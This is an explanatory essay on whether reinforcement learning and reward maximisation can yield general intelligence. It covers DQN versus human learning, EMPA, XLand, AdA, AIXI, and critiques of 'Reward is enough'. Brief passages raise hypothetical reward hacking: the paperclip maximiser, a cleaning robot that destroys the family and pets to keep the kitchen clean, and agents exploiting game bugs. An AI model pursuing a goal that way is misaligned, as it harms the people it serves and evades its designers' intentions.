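Lake and colleagues also list new goals that a person playing Frostbite could adopt immediately, such as getting the lowest possible score, touching every floe exactly once, or beating a friend by only a little. A trained DQN would need substantial retraining for any of these goals, even though the screens and controls stay the same, because its Q-values estimate one particular kind of return. A person who understands how the floes move can use that knowledge for a different goal.

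One reviewer objected that people and DQN aren't solving the same task, because people arrive with years of experience of other problems while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point: people never start from scratch, and machines meant to learn like people shouldn't either. The reply is fair, but the 924 hours include the time DQN spent learning to see, which the human players had learned to do long before they played. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people have a better learning rule, though it does show that DQN has nothing like the knowledge people bring to a new game and no way of carrying knowledge from one game to the next.

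### What faster learners changed

Later agents overturned part of this comparison. All four DQN-type agents for which Delfosse and Blüml report Frostbite scores beat the professional's score of 4,335 after 200 million frames, so this family of algorithms can evidently plan several jumps ahead. But the same agents did far worse when the ice floes stopped moving, while people improved.

Deep reinforcement learning agents used to need hundreds of times as much play as a person, but results on the two-hour Atari benchmark show that some now need less. The agents in those tests still train separately on each game, so learning one game doesn't help them learn another.

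*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent called EMPA that learns games roughly as fast as people do. It treats a new game as a set of unknown rules, such as "this kind of object kills the player" or "that kind can be pushed". It considers many possible sets and favours those that best explain what it has seen. It explores by making different kinds of objects touch for the first time, since a first contact often reveals a rule. It then uses the most likely rules to simulate the future and search for a plan.

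The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games that were simpler than Atari's but often had fewer rewards. They measured learning efficiency as:

κ = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

An agent that finishes all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. One that finishes two of the five in 250,000 steps scores about 1,600 times less. EMPA came within a factor of ten of human efficiency in 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN, a common variant of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22 of them. In a version of Zelda that required three keys instead of one, Double DQN took 800,000 steps to reach the third level and never got past it, while people and EMPA finished every level within 2,000 steps.

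EMPA receives a symbolic list of objects, their positions and their collisions, so it never has to learn to detect them. It also describes possible rules in the same language the designers used to write the games. For a game with ten kinds of object, that language allows over 10³⁷ possibilities, but the right answer is always among them. EMPA was meant to model how people learn with the knowledge they already have, not to explain where that knowledge comes from. When its exploration was replaced with random actions of the kind DQN uses, it failed dramatically in many of the games. Its speed therefore came from how it chose what to try as well as from an easier interface.

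### Training on hundreds of thousands of games

If an agent fails because its training game never varied, an obvious remedy is to vary the game. Stooke and colleagues did this with XLand, a simulated 3D world that can generate a practically unlimited number of games. Players move through a landscape of ramps and platforms, pick up cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs, and compete or cooperate with up to two others. A program builds each player's goal from simple relations such as being near something, holding it or seeing it. For example, a goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. Each game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and a player receives a reward of 1 for every step on which its goal is met.

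The agent trained on 700,000 games. The test set contained 1,678 new combinations of world and game, each with seven different sets of fellow players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. People also designed 42 tasks by hand, including hide and seek and capture the flag. The agent had never played capture the flag in training, but in one test it found the opponent's cube and carried it back to its own base. Across the evaluation, it earned some reward in every task that a person could solve.

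Earning "some reward" is an undemanding standard, because an agent needs to meet its goal on only one step out of 900. The researchers also used a more demanding measure, but it compares an agent with the best mixture of their own agents, so it can't show how close the agent came to perfect play or a skilled person's play. Much of the behaviour they describe is sensible trial and error. The agent often moved things around until it recognized that it had met its goal, which works for many goals without a plan for any particular one.

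The agent did transfer to new games, but this relied on a good deal of design around the learning rule. A second process had to keep choosing new training tasks to suit the agent's current ability, instead of leaving it to learn from a fixed set. Each generation of agents also began by learning from the previous one. The designers gave the network its goal as a logical formula and built in a mechanism for weighing the alternatives in it.

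Further training also made the agent much better at new tasks. This took 100 million steps, or about 30 minutes of computation, while agents that started from scratch on the same tasks often failed completely. The earlier training transferred usefully, but the agent didn't learn a new game in minutes of play, since 100 million steps are about 154 days at XLand's normal speed.

The Adaptive Agent, or AdA, was built to improve at a new task over repeated attempts. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes how it trained in a second version of XLand, with added rules about what happens when objects meet. The world resets after each attempt but the agent's memory does not, so it can use what happened in one attempt to do better in the next. Over long training on many tasks, the learning rule adjusts the network's parameters until the agent is good at using its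 memory this way. It can then adapt to a new task without changing its parameters. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, because the agent learns how to learn.

*XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), which introduces a simpler and faster imitation of XLand, says agents of this kind adapt to new problems as quickly as people or faster. It also says that they need thousands of different tasks to train on, and that one training run of AdA takes five weeks. AdA's training is more like human learning than DQN's 38 days of Frostbite, since people also adapt quickly only after years of other experience. But AdA's experience was narrower than a person's, because it came from a single family of simulated tasks.

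### Are new games new domains?

Goertzel had raised this problem when DQN's results on 49 games came out. He called the work "good solid work in deep reinforcement learning" but not a breakthrough. He argued that Atari games are a small and special domain, where a system can do well while ignoring much of what any AI in the real world would have to deal with. Its designers can also tune it for "games of this type" without tuning it for a particular game. To impress him, a system would have to learn new domains.

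The second part of his argument has held up well. DQN's four-frame stack and small grey screens suit nearly every Atari game, but would not suit a task that depends on something that happened a minute ago. The 90 simple video games used to test EMPA provide more direct evidence. Years of improvement on Atari produced Rainbow, which learns much faster there than Double DQN, but Rainbow did no better on average on the 90 games. Tsividis and colleagues suspect that this is partly because people finish most of these games within 1,000 actions, when both agents are still acting almost at random.

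XLand doesn't meet Goertzel's objection either, because its 700,000 games are all one domain by his standard. Their goals and landscapes vary enormously, but every player has the same controls, the same kind of observation and the same physics. An agent trained there has never had to work out what its actions do in a world that works on different principles.

He doesn't explain where one domain ends and another begins, which weakens his standard because a critic could always call the next success part of the same domain as the last. Boxing and Seaquest, for example, share a joystick and a screen but require quite different skills. It also matters whether the method or the trained agent has to move between domains. Engineers have taken reinforcement learning from backgammon to video games, robots and language models by choosing new observations, actions and rewards each time, but a trained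 Atari agent can't make such a move by itself.

### Which ingredients the agents have

Game-playing agents can learn from delayed rewards, even when the delay is long, as Agent57 did in Skiing. They can learn their own visual features from pixels. Their designers can reuse one algorithm on dozens of games with very few changes. A system with general intelligence would probably need all of these abilities in some form.

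Standard Atari agents don't transfer what they learn in one game to another. XLand produced some transfer by varying the training tasks, as we would expect if the hard part is the observations and actions rather than the learning rule. AdA added fast learning of new tasks, again within one simulated world and after weeks of training. So reinforcement learning can produce these abilities, but DQN did not have them and would not have gained them from more play of the same game.

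The evidence for abstraction is weakest. A person who learns Freeway understands that the aim is to get across without being hit, and that stationary cars make this easier. The agents that failed had learned which joystick movements score points among moving cars. IMPALA's scores suggest that a better network can reduce this problem, and EMPA's scores suggest that the right concepts can largely remove it in simple games. But people supplied EMPA's concepts, and no agent here learned comparable ones from pixels and score.

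## Is maximising reward enough to produce general intelligence?

Maximising reward may be enough in principle, but nobody has shown that an agent could reach general intelligence this way with a feasible amount of experience. The best-known case for the idea is *Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton of DeepMind. They cite Atari agents as evidence but accept that those games are far narrower than the world an animal lives in. They argue that to earn much reward in a richer world, an agent would have to acquire the abilities that game-playing agents lack.

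### The hypothesis and the conjecture

Their reasoning fits into six steps:

1. Intelligence is a flexible ability to achieve goals.
2. A single number, the reward, can represent a wide variety of goals if the agent tries to maximise its total over time.
3. In a complex environment, even a simple goal takes many abilities to achieve well, including perception, memory, planning, language and social skill.
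4. An agent that is good at maximising reward in such an environment must therefore have those abilities.
5. The most general way to become good at maximising reward is to learn by trial and error.
6. A powerful enough learning agent in a rich enough environment will therefore develop general intelligence in practice.

Steps 1 to 4 lead to the reward-is-enough hypothesis, that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". It applies to any agent, however the agent acquired its abilities. Steps 5 and 6 add a separate conjecture about learning. Someone could accept the hypothesis but reject the conjecture. For example, they could think that all of a squirrel's abilities help it to eat, but that no program could learn those abilities from hunger alone.

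Silver and colleagues use the example of a squirrel, treating its brain as a decision-maker that receives sensations from the body, sends commands to the muscles and is rewarded for reducing hunger. To stay fed, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them and remember the places later. It also has to mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are, which takes some social intelligence. The single goal of reducing hunger accounts for all of these abilities and for why they work together.

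Silver and colleagues claim that abilities will appear as by-products of maximising a reward chosen for some other purpose. This goes further than saying that a particular behaviour can be trained by rewarding it directly, for example with a point for every correctly named object. They imagine an agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help or set up a company. They therefore expect the choice of reward to matter little.

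The best evidence from AI in "Reward is enough" is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Earlier Go researchers worked on openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had trouble combining the results. AlphaZero received a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. It learned all parts of the game together and found new openings. This is good evidence that one simple reward can produce many abilities within a board game, but those abilities are much more alike than seeing and talking are.

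Silver and colleagues argue that an agent that maximises reward has a reason to take into account parts of perception that the usual training method leaves out. Researchers usually train a vision system on labelled pictures and count its mistakes, but some mistakes matter more than others. Failing to recognise a crocodile is more dangerous for a swimmer than for someone walking past. Looking also takes time and energy, as when an animal turns its head to check for predators. And some perception requires action, such as hitting a nut with a rock to see whether it breaks.

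That makes it plausible that reward can determine what is worth seeing. It is less clear that reward can teach an agent to see, because one number per step carries very little information about what is in a picture. Silver and colleagues answer that an agent can also learn by predicting its next observations or by watching other agents, if this helps it earn more reward later. So they claim that reward is enough as a goal, and the agent may use any other signal it receives to reach that goal.

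"Reward is enough" (2021) treats language in the same way. An agent that understands a warning can avoid harm, and one that can negotiate may get more food. According to the paper, predicting text had brought great progress but probably wouldn't be enough, because people use language to achieve things, often in situations that no collection of text covers. This explains why an agent living among people would benefit from language, but not how it would get from random sounds to its first useful sentence, when almost nothing it said would earn a reward. Chatbots avoid this problem by learning from human text first.

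General intelligence is the last ability on Silver and colleagues' list. Legg and Hutter measured it by adding up an agent's results over many environments, but Silver and colleagues argue that a single environment can produce it if that environment is varied enough. For example, a fruit-eating animal may find a new tree every day, get injured or live through a drought, and each time it has to apply old experience to a new situation.

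### What the argument takes for granted

Silver and colleagues do not guarantee sample efficiency, which is how much an agent learns from a given amount of experience. They accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments and that a good agent may need algorithms nobody has discovered yet. These concessions are reasonable, but they make the conjecture hard to refute. If an agent fails after a billion steps, a defender can say it needed more steps or a better algorithm.

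Silver and colleagues also accept that some knowledge can't come from an agent's own rewards. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion the first time it meets one, so it must already know to run. Evolution supplies such knowledge in animals, and designers supply it in machines. Silver and colleagues expect it to matter less in rich environments, because nobody can prepare an agent for every possible life. A person might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, and might go blind or live through a war. This argument is convincing for particular facts but less so for general predispositions, such as a readiness to see the world as made of objects, which would be useful in any of those lives.

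The definition of the environment matters most for comparing the interface with the learning rule. Like Sutton and Barto's textbook, Silver and colleagues count an agent's body, including its sensors and muscles or motors, as part of the environment. A squirrel's environment therefore includes eyes that can pick out a nut and paws that can hold one. By this definition, the same brain in a body without eyes or paws would be in a different environment, perhaps one too limited to require much intelligence.

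A good interface is therefore a premise of the argument. If an agent fails because its camera is too coarse or its movements too clumsy, that doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the environment wasn't rich enough. The argument would work equally well whether the interface took a week or a century to design, so it can't settle whether the interface or the learning rule is harder. Glukhov makes the related point that a self-driving car's software could not have invented the lidar sensor by trial and error. An agent that already acts well can extend its own interface, as people did with telescopes, but it needs a good enough one to begin with.

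### Is the argument circular?

Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, argues that Silver and colleagues' case for reward is circular. On his reading, they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence by saying that it comes from maximising reward. He compares them to a Molière character who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

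The charge of tautology is fair against the first two steps, which amount to a definition, but not against the step about complex environments, which could be false. If an agent in a complex environment collected more pebbles than any rival for years using one clever trick, and could do nothing else, that environment would not have demanded general intelligence. But Silver and colleagues give no measure of complexity that is independent of the outcome, so a defender could reply that the environment must have been too simple. This makes the hypothesis very hard to test in its present form.

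Roitblat also argues that reward only selects among actions an agent already has. A mouse in a cave will not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, the possible moves and a method of searching through them, so it never had to learn that it was playing a game or that players take turns. He concludes that a general intelligence would have to formulate its own problems, and that selection can't do this.

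He is right about how much AlphaZero started with. But an agent can combine old actions into new behaviour, just as a typist with a few dozen keys can write a new book. AlphaZero's openings were new in this sense, although each move in them was available from the start. DQN also developed its own visual filters, a modest example of a learned representation. The mouse in the cave supports only the narrower conclusion that no reward will get an agent to do what its body can't.

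### Does it explain too much?

Glukhov objects that reward can explain any behaviour after the fact. He compares the hypothesis with *Homo economicus*, the imaginary person in economics who always maximises wealth. A typical innovator can expect to gain very little, or even lose slightly, because the rest of society captures most of the benefit. A defender of the theory can add "personal fulfillment" to the innovator's reward, but could have made a similar addition for someone who stayed in a safe job.

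This is a serious objection to the hypothesis as an account of people and animals, because nobody can observe their reward directly. Silver and colleagues base the squirrel's reward on hunger but say that survival time, pain or reproductive success would lead to similar abilities. The objection is weaker against the conjecture about machines, because engineers write down an artificial agent's reward before training and so can't adjust it afterwards to fit what the agent did.

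Glukhov also thinks that some achievements are inventions, which no amount of optimisation would produce. His example is sending a message over a noisy channel. The simplest protection is to send it several times. If N is the number of times, α is the cost of an error, β is the cost of each transmission and f is roughly the chance that a single transmission fails, the overall result is:

R(N) = −αf^N − βN

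With α at 100, β at 1 and f at 0.1, sending the message once gives −11, sending it twice gives −3, and sending it three times gives −3.1. An agent could discover by trial and error that sending it twice is best. Glukhov can't imagine an agent discovering block codes this way. A block code adds a short summary to each block of data so the receiver can repair some errors without a second copy.

Whether an agent could find a block code depends on its action space. If it can only change N, it never will. If it can write any program for encoding messages, block codes are among its options, and Glukhov does not prove that it couldn't find one in a reasonable time.

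### Can one number carry several goals?

Silver and colleagues say that a reward can be a weighted combination of goals. They do mean a single number, as *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) establishes from their text. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, a summary of that longer reply, object that weighted sums rule out some solutions. Suppose an animal can spend its day in one of three ways:

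| Plan | Food | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Forage in the open | 10 | 0 |
| Stay in the burrow | 0 | 10 |
| Forage near the burrow | 4 | 4 |

An animal that needs some food and some safety every day should forage near the burrow, but no weighting of the two will make it do so. With weights of one half each, the extremes of all food or all safety score 5 and the compromise scores 4. Any other weights raise the score of one of the extremes further. Alternating between the extremes doesn't help, because the animal would go hungry one day and be in danger the next.

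A single number can solve this problem if it isn't a weighted sum. For example, a designer could use the smaller of the two values, which is 4 for the compromise and 0 for the other plans. So the objection applies to the weighted combinations that Silver and colleagues mention, but not to every possible reward. However, the designer has to know the right formula beforehand.

Vamplew and colleagues are more persuasive about changes of goal. An agent that receives food and safety as separate numbers can learn about both and adjust when one becomes more urgent, while a fixed sum of the two discards that information. A DQN trained to play Frostbite has this weakness, because it needs retraining for every new goal. Vamplew and colleagues don't rule out that an agent maximising a single external reward could develop separate internal ones, but they think it more practical to build them in. That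 is a claim about engineering, and it doesn't show that a single reward is insufficient.

They also worry about what a successful agent would do, and compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a powerful AI harms everyone by pursuing a trivial goal. Glukhov raises a similar worry about a kitchen robot, described by Silver and colleagues, that is rewarded for cleanliness. It could keep the kitchen permanently clean by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. Such a robot might still be highly intelligent, so the example doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it does mean that designers would have to add constraints, each of which brings some human knowledge into the reward.

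### Goals that a reward can't express

The reward hypothesis is the claim that maximising reward can represent all goals. Sutton proposed it long before 2021, and Silver and colleagues distinguish it from their own claim. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

Abel, Dabney, Precup, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found goals that a Markov reward, the standard kind, can't express. A Markov reward depends only on what is happening now, not on what the agent did earlier. The paper's smallest example has two situations with two possible actions in each, which a delivery robot can illustrate. The robot always passes a front door and then a back door, and it can ring or stay silent at each. It has to ring at least once, and ringing at the front, the back or both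 is equally good.

If ringing at both doors is worth the same as ringing only at the front, then ringing and silence must earn the same reward at the back door. If ringing at both is also worth the same as ringing only at the back, then ringing and silence must earn the same reward at the front door. Staying silent at both doors is then worth as much as ringing, so the robot has no reason to ring.

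If the acceptable behaviours needn't be equally good, giving a point for each ring ranks all three above silence, although the robot will then always ring twice. A designer could also let the robot observe whether it has already rung and give it a point at the end of its route if it has. This makes all three equally good by changing the observations, without changing the learning rule.

Abel and colleagues proved that similar failures occur when the goal is a ranking of behaviours or of sequences of events. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or show that none exists.

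Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a goal can become a Markov reward. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles on histories. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two options, even if it likes them equally.
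- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** if it prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
- **Continuity:** if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by γ, a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

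The first four are standard axioms of rational choice, and they guarantee that every history has a numerical value, u. The last one lets this value build up one step at a time:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Here t is a step, h is everything that follows it, and r(t) is the reward for the step. If γ is 1 and a coin flip decides between a good meal and a bad one, the agent must be indifferent to whether a ten-minute wait comes before the good meal or the bad one.

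Some reasonable goals break these conditions. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues point out that a person may be unable to compare happiness and justice, which violates completeness, and that caring about risk can violate independence. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) works out when Markovian rewards can express goals with several objectives, risk-sensitive goals, and "modal" goals, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

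These results limit the reward hypothesis more than the claim that reward is enough for intelligence. That claim requires only one goal that a reward can express and that demands general intelligence. For example, an agent with a memory could learn to follow the doorbell instruction because doing so kept customers satisfied, without a special reward for ringing. The limits matter more to designers, who may be unable to express the goal they have in mind as a reward.

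### Could such an agent design agents?

In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Alexander considers the ability to design reinforcement learning agents, which Silver and colleagues left out. People can do this, so a general intelligence should be able to do it too. If no reward could lead an agent to learn it, reward would not be enough.

Alexander describes an environment that might teach an agent to design other agents. The agent must write a program for a "child" agent in a fixed number of keystrokes, together with a proof that the program is an agent and will never get stuck in an infinite loop. The environment then measures how good the child is and gives the parent that score as its reward. The fixed length prevents the parent from producing trivial programs for quick rewards, and the proof ensures that the measurement can finish. A good measure is hard to find. Legg and Hutter's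 is incomputable, so the environment would have to use an approximation or some other test. Alexander ran no experiment and takes no position on whether machines will be able to design agents.

A defender might say that no special environment is necessary, because a pebble collector could earn more reward by designing other agents to help it. Alexander replies that we can't know in advance that a task requires designing other agents. A clever agent may find a way around it, just as game-playing agents exploit bugs.

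### Which environments reward general intelligence?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo asks when training will lead to general intelligence rather than narrow tricks. The answer depends partly on how much better a general intelligence would do in the environment than a specialised agent, and partly on whether training can get there through a series of small improvements. For example, a general intelligence might be the best possible pebble collector, but each small improvement might only produce a better routine for searching one beach. In that case, the hypothesis of Silver and colleagues would be true but their conjecture would be false.

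Ngo's "easy paths hypothesis" is that many environments offer a manageable route to general intelligence. The "hard paths hypothesis" is that such environments are rare. The history of AI gives the hard paths hypothesis some support. Chess, Go and StarCraft all turned out to need less general intelligence than people had expected, and the programs that mastered them were good at little else.

Silver and colleagues expect some form of intelligence to emerge whatever the details of the environment, and point out that people acquire sophisticated abilities in every culture. But every child starts with a human brain already shaped by evolution, so people's ability to learn in different cultures doesn't show that a new learning agent would cope with different environments.

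Evolution looks like better evidence, since it produced general intelligence without anyone designing the environment for that purpose. Alexander doubts that it counts as learning from reward, because there is no score in nature, and it isn't obvious whether twenty weak children should count for more than three strong ones. Even if the analogy holds, there is a selection effect. Only beings with general intelligence can ask where it came from, so they will always find that their own environment produced it, however rare such environments are. Our existence shows that an environment can produce general intelligence, but it is little evidence of how likely that is.

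Many features of our ancestors' lives may have been necessary for general intelligence. Ngo's list includes large groups, cooked meat, cooperative hunting, long childhoods, teaching, nimble fingers and a flexible voice. He suggests imagining that other species had as many neurons as humans, without extra weight or energy use, and that their brains could evolve for a hundred million years while their bodies stayed the same. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many of these species should develop it. He expects that most wouldn't, because they live alone, can't handle complex tools or have little use for language. This is only his judgement, and the thought experiment doesn't completely remove the selection effect, since what holds for chimpanzees will probably resemble what held for us.

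Engineers have an advantage over evolution because they can put useful things into an environment on purpose. For example, an agent with access to human writing doesn't have to invent language. Ngo took the success of GPT-3, an early large language model, as a sign that the environment might matter less than he had thought. But GPT-3 learned by predicting text, so its success is evidence for learning from human data, not from reward.

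### The restatement of 2025

Silver and Sutton returned to the subject in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025). They argued that progress from human data alone was slowing, as TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) reports, and that agents should learn from their own experience instead. A passage quoted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) lists what would distinguish such agents:

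- They would learn over long streams of experience, not in short exchanges.
- Their actions and observations would connect them closely to their environment, and not only through conversation with people.
- Their rewards would come from what happens in the environment, not from people's judgement in advance.
- They would plan and reason about their experience, and not only in human terms.

In 2021, the interface, meaning the agent's actions and observations, was part of the definition of the environment. Silver and Sutton now treat it as something designers have to improve, because a chatbot that only exchanges messages has few ways to find out about the world. According to VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*, they also suggest "human-friendly" actions and observations such as user interfaces. The interface is therefore an obstacle, though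 not necessarily a harder one than the learning rule.

Rewards from the environment would be measured consequences of a program's actions. For example, a program that gives health advice could earn reward when a user's resting heart rate improves over several months, instead of when a reviewer likes its answer. Because reviewers can only reward advice that looks good, using measurements would let the program earn reward for advice that nobody expected to work. But health involves more than heart rate, so the problem of combining several goals returns. *Experience Is More Than Reward* describes Silver and Sutton's solution, in which a high-level human goal guides a second process that selects and combines measurements. The essay objects that Silver and Sutton don't explain how this process would choose its measurements or what it would do when two of them conflict.

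Their example of the new approach is AlphaProof. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* reports that this DeepMind system reached medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by interacting with formal proof software. The software can check every step of a proof, so it provides an unusually reliable reward. AlphaProof is therefore good evidence that learning from experience works in mathematics, but much weaker evidence that it works in areas such as health, where results are slow and ambiguous.

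In her McGill University slides, also titled *Reward is Enough*, Precup suggests "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a "maybe better" slogan for the 2021 paper. "Goals" allows for several objectives and for goals that no Markov reward can express, so the objections about single numbers are much weaker against this version. "Interaction" draws attention to the observations and actions that the original title left out.

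The new slogan leaves Ngo's question about environments open, but according to the slides, the natural world is rich enough and most environments in reinforcement learning research are "definitely NOT rich enough". If that is right, the agent faces a practical problem, because the natural world can't be sped up. Agent57 could get its decades of practice at Skiing only because a simulator can run many games at once and much faster than real time.

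## Why would the learning rule be the small part?

People have argued from theory, evolution, biology and engineering that the learning rule is the small part of an intelligent agent. All four arguments make it plausible that a good rule could be short. But they differ on where the rest of the difficulty lies, and only some of them imply that it lies in perception and action. A short rule can also be hard to discover or require too much computation to run.

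### AIXI, an ideal agent in one equation

Around 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an ideal reward-maximiser called AIXI. It assumes that some unknown computer program is producing everything it observes. It considers every program that fits its experience so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. The equation is easier to read with its last term, w, on a separate line:

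next action = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜ, rₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘ, rₜ₊ₘ) (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ) · w

w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q for which U(q, a₁ … aₜ₊ₘ) = o₁r₁ … oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| aₜ, oₜ, rₜ | The action, observation and reward at step t |
| m | How many steps ahead the agent looks |
| Σ(oₜ, rₜ) | A sum over every observation and reward that could come next |
| max and arg max | The value of the best action, and the best action itself |
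| q | A program that could be producing the agent's experience |
| U | A universal computer, which runs q on the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards |
| ℓ(q) | The length of q in bits |

Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so AIXI treats the shorter one as 80% likely. The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for pressing left and nothing for pressing right. The longer one predicts 3 for right and nothing for left. If AIXI looks only one step ahead, left is worth 0.8 and right is worth 0.6, so it presses left and then discards whichever program was wrong. When it looks further ahead, it also considers what it would learn from each action. It therefore explores when it expects the information to increase later rewards by more than the immediate reward it gives up, whereas DQN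 explores by choosing actions at random.

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) argues that one line of mathematics could capture rational intelligence, because other simple rules have very complicated results. Repeating z → z² + c, for example, produces an endlessly detailed fractal.

AIXI also gets the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence, which likewise gives simple environments more weight. Legg and Hutter use the measure to compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. The basic learner scores higher because Deep Blue can't exploit even a trivial pattern outside chess. On this measure, an agent can be more general than an expert system and still be much simpler.

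### What the equation leaves out

AIXI is short only because it assumes unlimited computation. Hutter calls it more a theory or definition than an algorithm. In 2012 he described it as limit-computable, meaning that a program could produce a series of answers that approach the right one, but nobody could tell when to stop. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that exact AIXI is not even limit-computable. One obstacle is that no program can always tell whether two actions are exactly equally good. With a different definition of long-run value, an agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best is limit-computable.

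The equation also depends on a choice of programming language, because a program may be short in one language and long in another. This matters little for measuring complexity, since switching languages adds at most the length of a translator, but AIXI has no similar guarantee. Suppose a language has a one-symbol command for a world in which any movement ends all reward forever. An AIXI agent using this language could be so sure it was in that world that it never moved, and so never found out it was wrong. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, conclude that the Legg-Hutter measure is "entirely subjective". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the measure's wide range of environments but rejects the justification of its weights by Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

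*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) replies that for prediction, the language matters only when there is little data. Designers can also put prior knowledge before the data, up to the whole of science. This is a reasonable answer, but it means adding a great deal of knowledge to the short equation. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI, because agents that start with knowledge of Earth do better here. Hutter agrees that a robot with an AIXI brain would have to learn vision, language and motor skills from scratch, and says that without a teacher it would run out of battery.

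### What a working version could play

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Veness, Ng and colleagues, including Hutter and David Silver, built a version of AIXI that runs on an ordinary workstation. Their agent considers a large family of simple prediction trees rather than every program. These trees predict the next bit of experience from up to 96 recent bits. The agent also samples possible futures rather than examining all of them. It samples between a few hundred and 25,000 per move, depending on the task, and concentrates on the promising ones.

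In tests, the agent had to learn nine small tasks by trial and error, without being given the rules. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. The agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door, earns 10 for finding the gold, and loses 1 each time it listens for the tiger, which gives the right answer only 85% of the time. If it listens once and then opens the other door, it loses 6.5 points on average, not counting the listening penalty. If it hears the tiger twice on the same side, opening the other door gains it about 6.7 points on average, again before the penalty.

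It came close to optimal play on eight of the tasks, including these six:

| Task | Size of observation | Steps of experience | Search time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with four cells | 1 bit | 5,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| Mouse looking for cheese in a maze | 4 bits | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent | 2 bits | 10,000 | 2.5 seconds |
| Tiger and gold | 2 bits | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
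| Tic-tac-toe against a random opponent | 18 bits | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Poker with three cards | 4 bits | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

The ninth was a version of Pacman. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. At each step it received 16 yes-or-no answers about things like nearby walls, visible ghosts and the smell of food, rather than an image of the screen. DQN's four small grey screens contain about 226,000 bits, roughly 14,000 times as much.

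Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound. Its success fits the idea that one general rule can learn many tasks, but the designers had done almost all of the perception for it. In 2012 Hutter hoped that a variant would learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games. A year later DQN learned seven of them from pixels, using a neural network instead of an approximation to AIXI.

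### The evolutionary timeline

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could play checkers like an adult but could not see or move like a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, supports a similar view with a timeline of evolution, which he also used in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991):

| What appeared | When, according to Brooks |
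|---|---|
| Single-celled life | 3.5 billion years ago |
| Photosynthetic plants | About 2.5 billion years ago |
| Fish and other vertebrates | 550 million years ago |
| Mammals | 250 million years ago |
| Primates | 120 million years ago |
| Immediate predecessors of the great apes | 18 million years ago |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million years ago |
| Agriculture | 19,000 years ago |
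| Writing | Less than 5,000 years ago |

Brooks infers that reasoning, language and expert knowledge are "all rather simple" once an animal can sense and move through its surroundings. Some of his dates are too early (farming is closer to 12,000 years old), but correcting them wouldn't change the pattern.

His robots show how much a suitable interface can do. Tom and Jerry were toy cars with three infrared sensors at the front and one at the back. Each sensor gave one bit, which switched on when something came within that sensor's set distance. A program small enough for a chip with 256 logic gates let the cars wander, avoid obstacles and follow moving objects. The cars didn't learn. Their designers chose both the sensors and the responses, so the example supports the importance of the interface but provides little evidence about learning rules.

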